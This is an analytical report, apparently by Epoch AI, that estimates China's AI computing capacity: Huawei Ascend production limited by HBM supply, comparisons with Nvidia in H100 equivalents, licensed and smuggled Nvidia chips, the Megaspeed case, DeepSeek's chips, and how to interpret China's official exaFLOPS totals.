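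The same count contradicts part of Patel and colleagues' September 2025 forecast. They wrote that Huawei would make fewer Ascends in 2026 than in 2025 if no more foreign HBM came in. Smuggling continued, but it accounts for only a small part of Epoch AI's total. The forecast was too low because they underestimated how many chips Huawei would make without HBM. They had considered slower memory and judged it unsuitable for leading language models or large-scale inference. Huawei designed the 950PR around such memory anyway, for the stage of inference in which a model reads the user's text, which needs a lot of calculation but less traffic to and from memory. Patel and colleagues' estimate for chips with Chinese HBM has held up much better, since Epoch AI now estimates that number at 240,000.

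By then, American officials had gone from low estimates to high ones. In December 2025, the House Select Committee on China (2025) objected to the administration's decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. It quoted a press report that the decision had relied partly on estimates of "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. Six months earlier, the official estimate had been at most 200,000 Ascends of any kind, and no factory could grow fast enough to explain the difference. The higher figure is close to what Patel and colleagues thought China's factories could make with unlimited memory. Epoch AI expects 430,000 910Cs.

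Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, Cambricon, Baidu's Kunlunxin and Hygon together had 19%, or about 380,000, of the 2 million accelerators that IDC counted in China in the first half of 2026. Adding Huawei's brings the total to about 950,000 Chinese-designed chips in six months, 60% of them from Huawei. If that share holds and Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei is right, Chinese companies will supply roughly 2.5 million AI chips this year. IDC assigns chips to the company that sells them, so some of the dies may have been made abroad. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for 80% of the computing capacity of Chinese chips, which would put the national total at about 1.1 million H100e.

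### Why chip counts flatter Huawei

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, about four times as many as Huawei. Nvidia's chips would be equivalent to 23 million H100s in computing capacity, 26 times Huawei's 880,000. The average Nvidia chip counts as 3.9 H100s and the average Huawei Ascend as 0.59, so comparing chip counts greatly understates Nvidia's lead.

Chip counts also overstate Huawei's growth. Its output rises by nearly 90% from 2025 to 2026, from 800,000 chips to 1.5 million, but the new Ascend 950 is slower than the 910C on the measure Epoch AI uses. If a 910B is half as fast as a 910C, the total computing power of the chips rises by only a little over 50%, from about 575,000 H100e to 880,000.

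Huawei's chips compare better with Nvidia's on memory speed. The 950DT reads memory at 4 terabytes a second, half the speed of Nvidia's B300, while the B300 is nearly seven times as fast at 4-bit calculation. Epoch AI assumes prices of about $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for the B300, which would make the two chips equal in memory speed per dollar. All the Ascends in the 2026 forecast would together have at most 8% of the total memory speed of Nvidia's chips, about twice Huawei's share by H100e. A Chinese company that mainly runs finished models may reasonably care more about memory speed than about H100e.

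In practice, Huawei's software probably widens the gap with Nvidia. According to McGuire, DeepSeek's researchers found that a 910C performed 60% as well as an H100, although its peak speed is 79% of the H100's. DeepSeek also tried to train a model on Ascend chips with Huawei's engineers on hand, but couldn't complete a run and went back to Nvidia's.

Another estimate shows a gap of similar size. Feith (2026), in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, cited a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that Huawei will produce 1% to 2% as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. Epoch AI's figure is just under 4%, but it compares Huawei with Nvidia alone. If other American designers add half as much capacity as Nvidia, Epoch AI's figure would fall to about 2.5%.

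### Huawei's roadmap to 2030

Huawei published a three-year plan for its AI chips in September 2025 and has since extended and accelerated it. A company can easily publish a roadmap and quietly revise it later, so a roadmap alone is weak evidence. This one is more believable because Huawei admitted in it that the chips planned for 2026 would have less processing power than the 910C. The 950PR also arrived in 2026, as planned.

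Epoch AI tested a plan in which Huawei doubles the speed of its chips in each of the next two generations, making the Ascend 970 of late 2028 four times as fast as the 950. American export controls keep the best chip-printing machines out of China, and SMIC's next process will probably fit only about 20% more transistors into the same area. The remaining factor of 3.3 would have to come from larger dies, more dies per package or better designs.

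In the yield calculation, doubling the size of the Ascend 950's dies to 800 square millimetres would cut the number on a wafer from 143 to about 65, and the share that work from 35% to 12%. A wafer would then give eight good dies instead of 50. Each would be twice as fast, but together they would supply only a third as much computing capacity. SMIC's yields should improve by 2028, which would reduce this loss. Huawei can also put more small dies in each package, but then a failure during packaging ruins more silicon and memory.

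In September 2026, Huawei raised its target to a sevenfold performance gain over two chip generations, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). Part of the gain comes from redesigning the chips for short number formats, so customers who need longer formats will see a smaller gain. If Huawei means 4-bit speed, the target is 14 petaFLOPS, which is seven times the 950's 2 petaFLOPS and about level with the 13.5 of Nvidia's current B300. Somala and Bye still expect Huawei to remain about four years behind Nvidia through 2030.

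Nvidia is improving its chips too. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's best chip to be about 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's in 2027, up from about seven times now. McGuire estimated 17 times by comparing the two companies' roadmaps, and Feith repeated that figure to the Senate. These estimates agree partly because they rely on the same published plans, so they would all be wrong if Nvidia missed its dates. Nvidia's plans do slip. According to recent reports, its densest racks of Rubin Ultra chips, which Epoch AI's forecast for 2028 relies on, will not arrive until that year.

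After 2030, Huawei hopes to get around its limit on transistor size by stacking one layer of logic on another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. By 2031, it aims to match the transistor density of a far more advanced manufacturing process. Huawei says its first stacked phone chip, due in 2026, fits 54% more transistors into the same area. But phone chips are much easier to stack than large AI chips, because both layers have to work and smaller dies are less likely to have defects. If 70% of phone dies work, about half of stacked pairs would work, compared with about 1% of pairs of 800-square-millimetre dies. The first stacked Ascend is due in 2030, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia to stack denser dies in 2028.

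Huawei also needs memory for these chips. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis' forecast that CXMT will devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls from 75% to 65% as other Chinese chip designers compete for it. Under these assumptions, Huawei would make about 1 million H100e with Chinese HBM in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output.

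That 1% covers only Huawei chips with Chinese-made HBM. It excludes chips with stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM and chips with slower memory, which together make up 84% of the Ascends in Epoch AI's 2026 forecast. If Huawei also made 2 million chips with slower memory in 2028, each as fast as an H100, its total would be 3 million H100e, or about 3% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI sees no sign in the roadmap's memory specifications that Huawei intends to rely on slower memory, but a shortage of HBM could change Huawei's plans, as it did with the 950PR.

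### The case that outsiders underrate China

Outsiders have tended to underestimate Huawei's chip output. The Commerce Department's maximum estimate was a quarter of the likely total, McGuire's aggressive scenario for 2025 was about right, and Huawei's shipments grew in 2026 although SemiAnalysis had expected its output to shrink without new foreign memory. People who think Western analysts underestimate China can reasonably doubt that current forecasts are more accurate.

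Huawei's supporters argue that its real strength is connecting many chips, which single-chip comparisons miss. The House Select Committee on China acknowledged that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 Ascend chips, outperforms Nvidia's rack of 72 Blackwell chips on one benchmark. It needs more than five times as many chips to do so. Huawei plans to sell a "SuperPoD" of 8,192 Ascend 950s by the end of 2026. Epoch AI thinks Huawei competes best with these large systems. They suit models that split their work among many specialised parts, because spreading the parts over more chips leaves each chip fewer to hold and run.

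Every chip in Nvidia's rack can exchange data with any other at full speed. Huawei's SuperPoD is less uniform. It has 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group and eight groups in total, and data for a distant chip has to cross links that thousands of other chips share. Huawei advertises the rate at which a chip can send data into this network, which may be much higher than the rate at which the data reaches a distant chip. Huawei doesn't publish the measurements that would show the difference.

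Better connections also can't increase the number of chips. A full SuperPoD has about 4,100 H100e, equal to 23 of Nvidia's Blackwell racks. A year's output of 1.5 million Ascends would fill about 180 SuperPoDs. Even if Huawei's customers used twice as large a share of their chips' peak speed as Nvidia's customers do, the 26-fold gap in 2026 would still be 13-fold.

New factories matter more for the total. Huawei is building its own, and Patel and colleagues report that it has bought more than $9 billion of chip-making tools. Some reports suggested that these factories could together outproduce SMIC in 2026. But Patel and colleagues thought SMIC could already make as many dies as Huawei could pair with memory, so more die factories wouldn't raise output until the memory shortage eased.

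Huawei's output could rise very quickly if the HBM shortage eased. Patel and colleagues thought it could make 5 million 910Cs with unlimited HBM, which would come to nearly 4 million H100e, or about 17% of Nvidia's output in 2026. Huawei's output is therefore limited more by a shortage of HBM than by a lack of factories, and China is investing heavily in HBM. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make almost 15% of the world's ordinary memory wafers in 2026, and the company can convert production lines to HBM. Export controls on the tools it needs have gaps, because Japanese suppliers can still sell some that American companies can't.

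Epoch AI tested this possibility with a deliberately optimistic scenario for 2030, in which China processes 2 million memory wafers a month and uses 30% of them for HBM, 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100e a year, up to twenty times its 2026 output but no more than 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. For Huawei to match Nvidia by 2030, this scenario would have to be too low by a factor of more than five, a bigger error than the one in the 2025 testimony, and Nvidia's output would have to stop growing in 2028.

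## How many foreign AI chips reach China?

Chinese companies also use large numbers of foreign AI chips, mostly Nvidia's, despite American export controls. They bought some under licences from the US Commerce Department and others before the department restricted those models. Smugglers have supplied more, and some Chinese companies use chips in data centres abroad, usually by renting them. An estimate of "China's chips" may cover all of these channels or only one, and speakers often don't say which.

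### What counts as China's capacity

Analysts can count chips by location, by ownership or by use. The results differ mainly for chips abroad.

| How a Chinese company gets the chips | Located in China | Chinese-owned | Usable by a Chinese company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed sale, once delivered | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sale before the limits applied | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Smuggling | Yes | Yes | Yes |
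| Purchase by an overseas subsidiary | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rental abroad | No | No | Until the lease ends |

Counting the chips Chinese developers use, wherever they are, gives a better idea of which models they could train next year. Counting only the chips in China better measures what the country would keep if Washington cut off access, because a new rule can end a lease in Malaysia but can't remove a chip from Shanghai. In November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI then cancelled a $150 million lease of Nvidia's B300 chips, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. At an assumed $3 to $5 per chip-hour, that sum would have rented about 3,400 to 5,700 chips for a year.

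Analysts have to apply the same definition to both countries. According to Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) in the SemiAnalysis article *No Red Flags*, Chinese companies may legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. A comparison that counts American chips by location and Chinese chips by use would count the chips at such a site twice.

### Approved chips and delivered chips

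In December 2025, President Trump decided to allow H200 sales to China, but only to approved customers and with a quarter of each sale going to the US Treasury. The resulting rule in the Federal Register (2026) allows case-by-case licences for chips with a "total processing performance" below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Total processing performance is peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the length of the numbers in bits. The H200's is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. A Blackwell chip's is about 40,000, so it doesn't qualify.

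Licensing records are normally confidential, but in November 2026 Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his legal authority to publish some. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) lists 3.4 million AI chips requested for China and more than 879,000 approved. These totals cover December 2025 to May 2026, according to the Reuters report *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* in The Straits Times.

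Very few of the approved chips are known to have arrived. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) lists several of the largest approvals, which the records mark "not shipped". In July, Kessler told Congress of "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The Financial Times later reported that ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 H200s each, as relayed in Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Those 20,000 chips are a little over 2% of the approved number. Other buyers may have received unreported shipments, but Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China by November.

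Beijing held up most of the sales. In January, China approved purchases of more than 400,000 H200s by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, but required permission for each purchase, according to The Business Times' *China approves first batch of Nvidia H200 chip imports*. By August it wanted most of the licensed chips to stay in Hong Kong. Tom's Hardware points out that Nvidia's stock of about 500,000 H200s, built largely for Chinese customers, would need about 625 MW of IT power, more than the roughly 581 MW that Hong Kong's data centres have in total.

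An H200 counts as one H100e, so the approved chips would have come to roughly 880,000 H100e. Epoch AI expects Huawei's entire 2026 output to be about the same, so counting the approvals as deliveries would have added about a year of Huawei's output to estimates of China's supply.

The 3.4 million figure is an even worse guide to supply, and a poor measure of demand too. Buyers who expect officials to ration chips have a reason to ask for more than they need, as developers do in the Texas queue. Several buyers also had approval for chips from two suppliers. DiDi, a ride-hailing company, had approval for 24,780 chips from Nvidia and 75,000 from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, while Baidu, which develops AI models and runs China's largest search engine, had approval for 43,000. DiDi probably didn't want almost 100,000 chips, only the option to buy them. The 3.4 million figure does show that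 many Chinese buyers preferred foreign chips to domestic ones at the time.

### Nvidia's 678,000 units

IDC counted far more Nvidia chips arriving in China than licence records can explain. Baptista and Pan reported that IDC's count was 678,000 Nvidia accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026, 44% fewer than a year earlier. That implies about 1.2 million in the first half of 2025. Nvidia could sell its H20 chip there without a licence until April of that year.

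IDC didn't specify which Nvidia products it counted or whether its count included smuggled chips. If all 678,000 were smuggled Blackwell chips in servers of eight, at about $400,000 a server, they would have cost around $34 billion. SemiAnalysis, which thinks smuggling is very large, finds only about $11 billion of suspect trade in public statistics for 2026. So most of IDC's units were probably either weaker chips that Nvidia could legally sell or chips that distributors already held.

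In October 2025, by contrast, Huang said that Nvidia was "100% out of China" and that its market share there had fallen from 95% to 0%. He was most likely talking about Nvidia's own sales of advanced chips, while IDC's figure of 34% is for a market that includes less advanced ones, so both may be accurate.

Bernstein analysts expected Nvidia's share to be about 8% for 2026, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). Applied to IDC's total of 2 million accelerators for the half-year, that share would be 160,000 chips. The two firms evidently count different things, because they also disagree about 2025. Bernstein gave Nvidia and Huawei roughly equal shares for that year, while in IDC's figures for the first half, Nvidia shipped about four times as many chips as Huawei.

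### Testing the trade figures

Smuggled chips don't appear in licence records, so analysts look for them in other data. SemiAnalysis compares the number of GPUs leaving the factories with the number in known data centres outside China, and suspects that many of the missing chips are in China. This method depends on a nearly complete list of data centres. Chips can also be missing because they are in a warehouse or at one of the many sites that no analyst has examined.

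In December 2026, Nanos and colleagues published a second kind of evidence, mirror statistics, which compare one country's recorded exports with its partner's recorded imports of the same goods. The value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan reports exporting to China.

As they explain, a gap like this can arise without any smuggling, because Taiwan records where it sends goods and China records where they were made. Suppose 75 Taiwanese servers of equal value end up in China, one directly and 74 through Malaysia. Taiwan records one server sent to China, China records 75 servers from Taiwan, and both records are accurate. The ratio therefore shows only that most of the Taiwanese servers that reach China go through other countries. It can be very large even when the total trade is small, if direct shipments are much smaller.

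The case for smuggling therefore depends on price. The trade code covers ordinary servers as well as AI servers, and many ordinary ones are legal to sell to China. But Nanos and colleagues divide the value of servers from Malaysia and Indonesia by the number of units and get an average of $350,000 to $450,000, after a steep rise in 2026. They write that only one type of chip costs $400,000, though that is the price of a server with eight of Nvidia's best chips, not of any single AI chip. At the $40,000 per chip that Epoch AI assumes for the B300, the eight chips alone would cost $320,000.

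A simple mixture shows how much the average reveals. Suppose an ordinary server costs $20,000 and an AI server $450,000. To reach an average of $400,000, AI servers must make up

(400,000 − 20,000) ÷ (450,000 − 20,000) ≈ 88%

of the units and 99% of the value. If the AI equipment instead travels as complete racks at $3.5 million each, racks need to be only 11% of the units, but they still make up about 96% of the value. So if customs officials recorded the units and prices correctly, most of the money went on AI hardware.

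The records could be wrong. An importer might declare a cabinet of twenty ordinary servers as one unit, which would also produce a price of $400,000. Importers sometimes overstate prices to move money out of a country with capital controls. Licensed H200s can't explain much of the trade, since 20,000 of them would fill 2,500 servers worth about $1 billion. On balance, the price is fairly good evidence of large shipments of restricted chips, but Nanos and colleagues are wrong to call trade statistics "infallible".

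They also note that servers shipped to China have a higher average price than those shipped to the United States. AI servers may therefore make up a larger share of the shipments to China, but this does not show that China receives more of them than the United States does.

### From 1.5 GW to a number of chips

SemiAnalysis states its overall estimate in power instead of chips. Nanos and colleagues write that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. They don't specify the type of power, the mix of chips or the starting date. If the figure is IT power and the chips are all Blackwells, the number depends on the power each chip needs with its share of the servers and other equipment:

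1.5 GW ÷ 2.06 kW per chip ≈ 730,000 chips

1.5 GW ÷ 1.74 kW per chip ≈ 860,000 chips

The 2.06 kilowatts per chip is the average at Abilene, and the 1.74 is for a 1,000-watt chip with Epoch AI's usual overhead. Both give about 2 million H100e. If the 1.5 GW is facility power, dividing by 1.4 cuts the range to about 520,000 to 620,000 chips. If the chips are all H100s, which draw less power, there could be 1.2 million of them, but that is only 1.2 million H100e.

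The trade statistics support only part of this total. At $350,000 to $450,000 per eight-chip server, $11 billion would buy 200,000 to 250,000 chips, or about 0.35 to 0.5 GW, which is at most a third of 1.5 GW. The $11 billion covers only 2026, and not all of it is direct trade with China. Nanos and colleagues believe that re-exports from the United States are the largest source of diverted chips, but only SemiAnalysis' customers can see the details.

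In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Epoch AI has estimated the total through the end of 2025 at about 660,000 H100e, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

| Source | Period | Central estimate | Range |
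|---|---|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100e | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Trade statistics, converted | 2026 | About 550,000 H100e | 490,000 to 630,000, from server prices alone |
| SemiAnalysis' 1.5 GW, converted | Apparently through late 2026 | About 2 million H100e | 1.2 to 2.2 million, depending on the chips |

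Adding the converted trade figure for 2026 to Epoch AI's central estimate gives 1.2 million H100e. That is well below 2 million, but it matches what the 1.5 GW would be if the chips were mostly H100s. Adding the same trade figure to Epoch AI's upper limit gives 2.2 million. SemiAnalysis's estimate is therefore at the high end of what the other evidence allows.

Even the high figure, 1.5 GW, is only five to eight weeks of Nvidia's sales at the October 2026 rate, so a small percentage error in counting chips elsewhere could create or erase it. The amount is large for China, though, because two million H100e is more than twice what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

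### Nvidia's denials and Megaspeed

In May 2025 Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*. At another time he said Nvidia had tested and sampled data centres around the world and found no diversion. On 1 December 2026 he testified to two House committees behind closed doors for nearly 12 hours. He acknowledged having seen reports of smuggling, and said Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them.

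Accounts differ on what else Huang conceded. *US lawmaker says Nvidia chief acknowledged some chips 'diverted' to China* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, wrote that Huang now agreed that "some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China". *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (NPR, carried by WXXI News, 2026) reports Meeks as saying that Huang had accepted that some American AI chips were diverted but hadn't specifically said they were Nvidia's. The Republican majority said that Huang had refused to say whether he stood by his earlier denials. The committees plan to release a transcript.

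None of these statements includes a quantity. Nvidia could have found no evidence of diversion and believed its customers were innocent even if hundreds of thousands of its chips had gone to China. Dan Traficonte, an expert on technology competition at Northeastern University, told CBS News that Nvidia could have done its best to track its chips and still missed diversion by a determined customer.

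**Megaspeed**, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips and rents them out, is the best-known suspect. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* gives the official timeline. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and requested Nvidia's sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the next month, and American agents inspected its site. The Justice Department then took over. The two departments confirmed the criminal investigation in November 2026, without announcing charges against Megaspeed or its former chief executive, Alice Huang.

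Singapore's police opened a separate investigation in December 2025, according to UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*. Megaspeed denies any illegal transfers, and Nvidia said that month that its own review had found no evidence of diversion. However, Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a New York Times report that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after the "no sell" listing. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission.

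Nvidia's review lost credibility in November, after reports that Jensen Huang had had an affair with Alice Huang (no relation), whom US officials believe to be a Chinese intelligence asset. He testified that he didn't believe she was one. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told the House committees that one "must consider the possibility" that Jensen Huang had wanted him to talk to the government about Megaspeed as a favour to her, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). The committee's Republican majority chose the highlights in that summary. Teter's remark casts doubt on Jensen Huang's motives, but it is not evidence about where the chips went.

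Tom's Hardware describes an October 2025 allegation that Megaspeed helped move about $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China. At $50,000 per chip, including its share of the server, that is about 40,000 chips, or roughly 5% of the 730,000 to 860,000 implied by SemiAnalysis' estimate. Even if the whole allegation is true, most of the 1.5 GW would have to come from elsewhere. American prosecutors have charged 17 people in six other investigations, involving chips worth billions of dollars. At the same price, each billion dollars buys about 20,000 chips, so these cases support an estimate of at least tens of thousands of chips.

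UA.News, citing the Financial Times, reports that Alibaba is Megaspeed's largest customer. Megaspeed's chips should be counted as chips abroad if they stayed in Malaysia and Alibaba rented them, but as smuggled chips if Megaspeed re-exported them to China. Alibaba might have used the same computing power in either case.

### Chips bought and rented abroad

Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries have also bought chips outright. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce a Biden-era rule on global access to AI chips. Over about the next year, subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia may have bought Blackwells and other advanced chips without licences. A supply-chain source told Reuters that the number of chips was in the hundreds of thousands, according to Quartz (2026).

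If the estimate refers to 300,000 Blackwells, that would be about 750,000 H100e, not much less than Huawei's expected output for 2026. But it comes from one anonymous source and may include weaker chips. The Commerce Department says such purchases have required licences since 2023. If so, many of these sales broke the rules even though the chips never entered China, and a count of illegal exports will be larger than a count of chips that entered China.

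### DeepSeek's 50,000 chips

The best-known claim about a Chinese company's chips concerns DeepSeek, whose R1 model alarmed American investors in January 2025 because DeepSeek appeared to have trained it cheaply. Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, told CNBC that he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 H100s. He said the company couldn't talk about them because of export controls.

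DeepSeek had disclosed much smaller numbers. It reported training V3, the model on which it built R1, with 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, and Nvidia could legally sell it in China until October 2023. The run took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on all 2,048 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, it cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek had also described an older cluster of 10,000 A100s, the generation before the H100.

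These disclosures don't contradict Wang, because the number of chips in one training run puts no upper limit on the number a company owns. SemiAnalysis addressed the total a week later. It estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, made up of roughly 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s. Only the H100s had been off limits throughout, and they were a fifth of the number Wang gave. An H20 has about 15% of an H100's peak 8-bit speed, so the whole stock came to:

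10,000 + 10,000 + 30,000 × 0.15 = 24,500 H100e

That is about half the computing capacity of 50,000 H100s. Wang may have repeated SemiAnalysis' figure with the wrong chip name, since its founder, Dylan Patel, had posted in November 2024 that DeepSeek had more than 50,000 Hopper GPUs.

Later disclosures and reports have added detail but no better total. In a *Nature* paper in September 2025, DeepSeek reported that it had used 512 H800s for R1's reasoning training, which cost $294,000, and acknowledged using A100s in preparatory work. In a letter that December, the House Select Committee on China cited a press report that DeepSeek had used banned Nvidia chips; Nvidia said it had no evidence to support the report. An unnamed US official told Reuters in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its newest model on Blackwells. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*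 (James, 2026) described an unconfirmed leaked transcript about DeepSeek's chip supply and reported that the company was training on Nvidia chips again after a failed attempt with Huawei's.

Reports that DeepSeek still trains on Nvidia hardware are fairly consistent, but they rely on anonymous or unconfirmed sources and give no chip count that outsiders could check. SemiAnalysis's January 2025 estimate is still the most detailed, but it is nearly two years old.

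## How much of the computing capacity China reports exists and is used?

The Chinese government, unlike the American one, publishes a national total for computing capacity on AI chips, which it calls "intelligent" computing capacity. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026), citing the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), put the total at 2,185 exaFLOPS (also written EFLOPS) at the end of June. That is about seven times the government's best-known earlier target, 300 exaFLOPS by 2025, but the two numbers use different units and cover different machines.

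### Two official series

MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* set yearly targets for 2023 to 2025. The 2025 target of 300 exaFLOPS covered all computing, including ordinary processors. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) gives its precision as 32 bits. According to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025), China already had 280 exaFLOPS at the end of 2024, of which 90 was AI capacity, so reaching the target required only 7% growth in a year.

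In August 2025 the head of the National Data Administration, another government body, announced 780 exaFLOPS of AI capacity alone, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity ranks second globally* (2025). Taken at face value, the two figures mean that capacity grew almost ninefold in eight months. The apparent growth is partly due to numerical precision, since CGTN (2026) gives the total for March 2026 at 16 bits.

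Even after conversion, the older figure of 90 exaFLOPS isn't comparable with the later totals. If it was true 32-bit speed, it equalled about 1.3 million H100s, and China would have lost two-fifths of its AI capacity by August. If officials had halved 16-bit speeds to get 32-bit ones, capacity would have grown more than fourfold. Neither change is believable, so the two bodies probably also count different facilities. For the same reason, the later totals can't show whether China reached its 2025 target.

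The two bodies still disagree, though by much less. Hu Jianbo, who runs the National Institute of Data Development, gave a figure of 2,400 exaFLOPS for June 2026 (Internet Info Agency, 2026), 10% above the ministry's figure for the same date. Hu reported growth of 50.9% since December, which is consistent with the 1,590 exaFLOPS that the National Data Administration gave for the end of 2025 in Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). Comparing the administration's December figure with the ministry's June figure would give growth of only 37%.

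### The total in H100e

Divided by the speed of one H100, the ministry's June total has two plausible values:

At 16 bits: 2,185 exaFLOPS ÷ 989 teraFLOPS ≈ 2.2 million H100e

At 8 bits: 2,185 exaFLOPS ÷ 1,979 teraFLOPS ≈ 1.1 million H100e

The ministry's March figure of 1,882 exaFLOPS is almost certainly measured at 16-bit precision, because CGTN labels the same figure as 16-bit. Assuming the 32-bit precision of the old target would give 33 million H100 equivalents, more than Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in all of 2026.

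Independent estimates suggest that most of China's reported 2.2 million H100e exists. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that Chinese companies can use 4.6 million H100e this year. About 1 million of that is in foreign clouds, according to the Russian-language *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, which leaves 3.6 million in China. Smuggled chips account for another fifth of the 4.6 million, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. Their owners have little reason to report them to a ministry, and excluding them lowers the estimate to about 2.7 million. The official total is lower, so it doesn't look inflated.

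The reported total also grew by about as much as chip supply would allow. The ministry's figure rose by 303 exaFLOPS between March and June, or about 306,000 H100e. IDC counted some 950,000 Chinese-designed chips in the first half of the year. If they averaged 0.59 H100e, like Huawei's, they added about 280,000 H100e a quarter. Nvidia's remaining sales in China could easily have made up the difference.

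Another independent estimate is weaker confirmation than it looks, because it depends heavily on an assumption about how many chips are in use. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated the total from demand for chatbots, video generation, surveillance and model training. It arrived at 2.8 million H100e, close to the 2.7 million that a colleague of the author had separately reached by counting chips. But the workloads needed only about 558,000 H100e, which the author divided by 20%, the assumed share of China's chips working at any moment. The plausible range given for that share, 10% to 30%, produces totals from 1.9 to 5.6 million.

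The "dark compute" comparison makes the official figure look far stranger than it is. The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026), an article from the South China Morning Post, compared the March total with China's entries in the TOP500 supercomputer ranking. That ranking measures 64-bit speed on machines whose owners choose to enter them, and it doesn't cover the AI chips in commercial data centres. The article estimates that the March total would fall to between 120 and 230 exaFLOPS at 64-bit precision. The lower end is about right if the chips are H100s, but the total would be about 30 exaFLOPS if they were Blackwells.

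A single American campus, Abilene, is designed for 400,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, which would provide 1,000 exaFLOPS at 16-bit precision. That is nearly half the capacity the ministry reports for all of China.

The ministry's new target is 9,800 exaFLOPS by 2030, according to TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026). At 16 bits that is about 9.9 million H100e, or 43% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make this year. Like the 2025 target, it is lower than current trends would deliver. 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026) reported 2,592 exaFLOPS for the end of September, up 146% in a year. Reaching the target from there would take growth of about 37% a year. IDC and Inspur, a Chinese server maker that would profit from the growth, forecast 10,524 exaFLOPS for 2030, according to Global Times'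 *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*.

### What 71.4% utilisation means

Along with its June total, the ministry reported a 71.4% utilisation rate for computing facilities nationwide. Digital China Summit's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) calls this a rack utilisation rate, which most likely means the share of rack space that holds equipment, not the share of chips in use. The rate covers ordinary data centres as well as AI ones.

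A filled rack may hold idle chips, so the rack occupancy rate is weak evidence of use. Whether it is evidence of how much capacity exists depends on what the ministry counts. If the total counts installed chips, empty racks don't affect it. If it counts what each facility could hold, and AI sites are as full as the average, only about 1,560 exaFLOPS was installed in June, or 1.6 million H100e. The independent counts make it more likely that the total counts installed chips.

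ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese workloads need about 558,000 H100 equivalents. If the country has 2.2 million, about a quarter of its capacity is in use. This figure is rough because it depends on guesses about how much Chinese companies use AI, and some of the work runs abroad. American fleets also lose a lot of time to testing, repairs and waiting, so low use wouldn't be unique to China.

### Horinger, building by building

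Satellite images can verify individual sites but not national totals. Huawei's campus at Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, is one of the best documented sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that it has 170 MW of IT power and computing capacity equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100s, from about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs.

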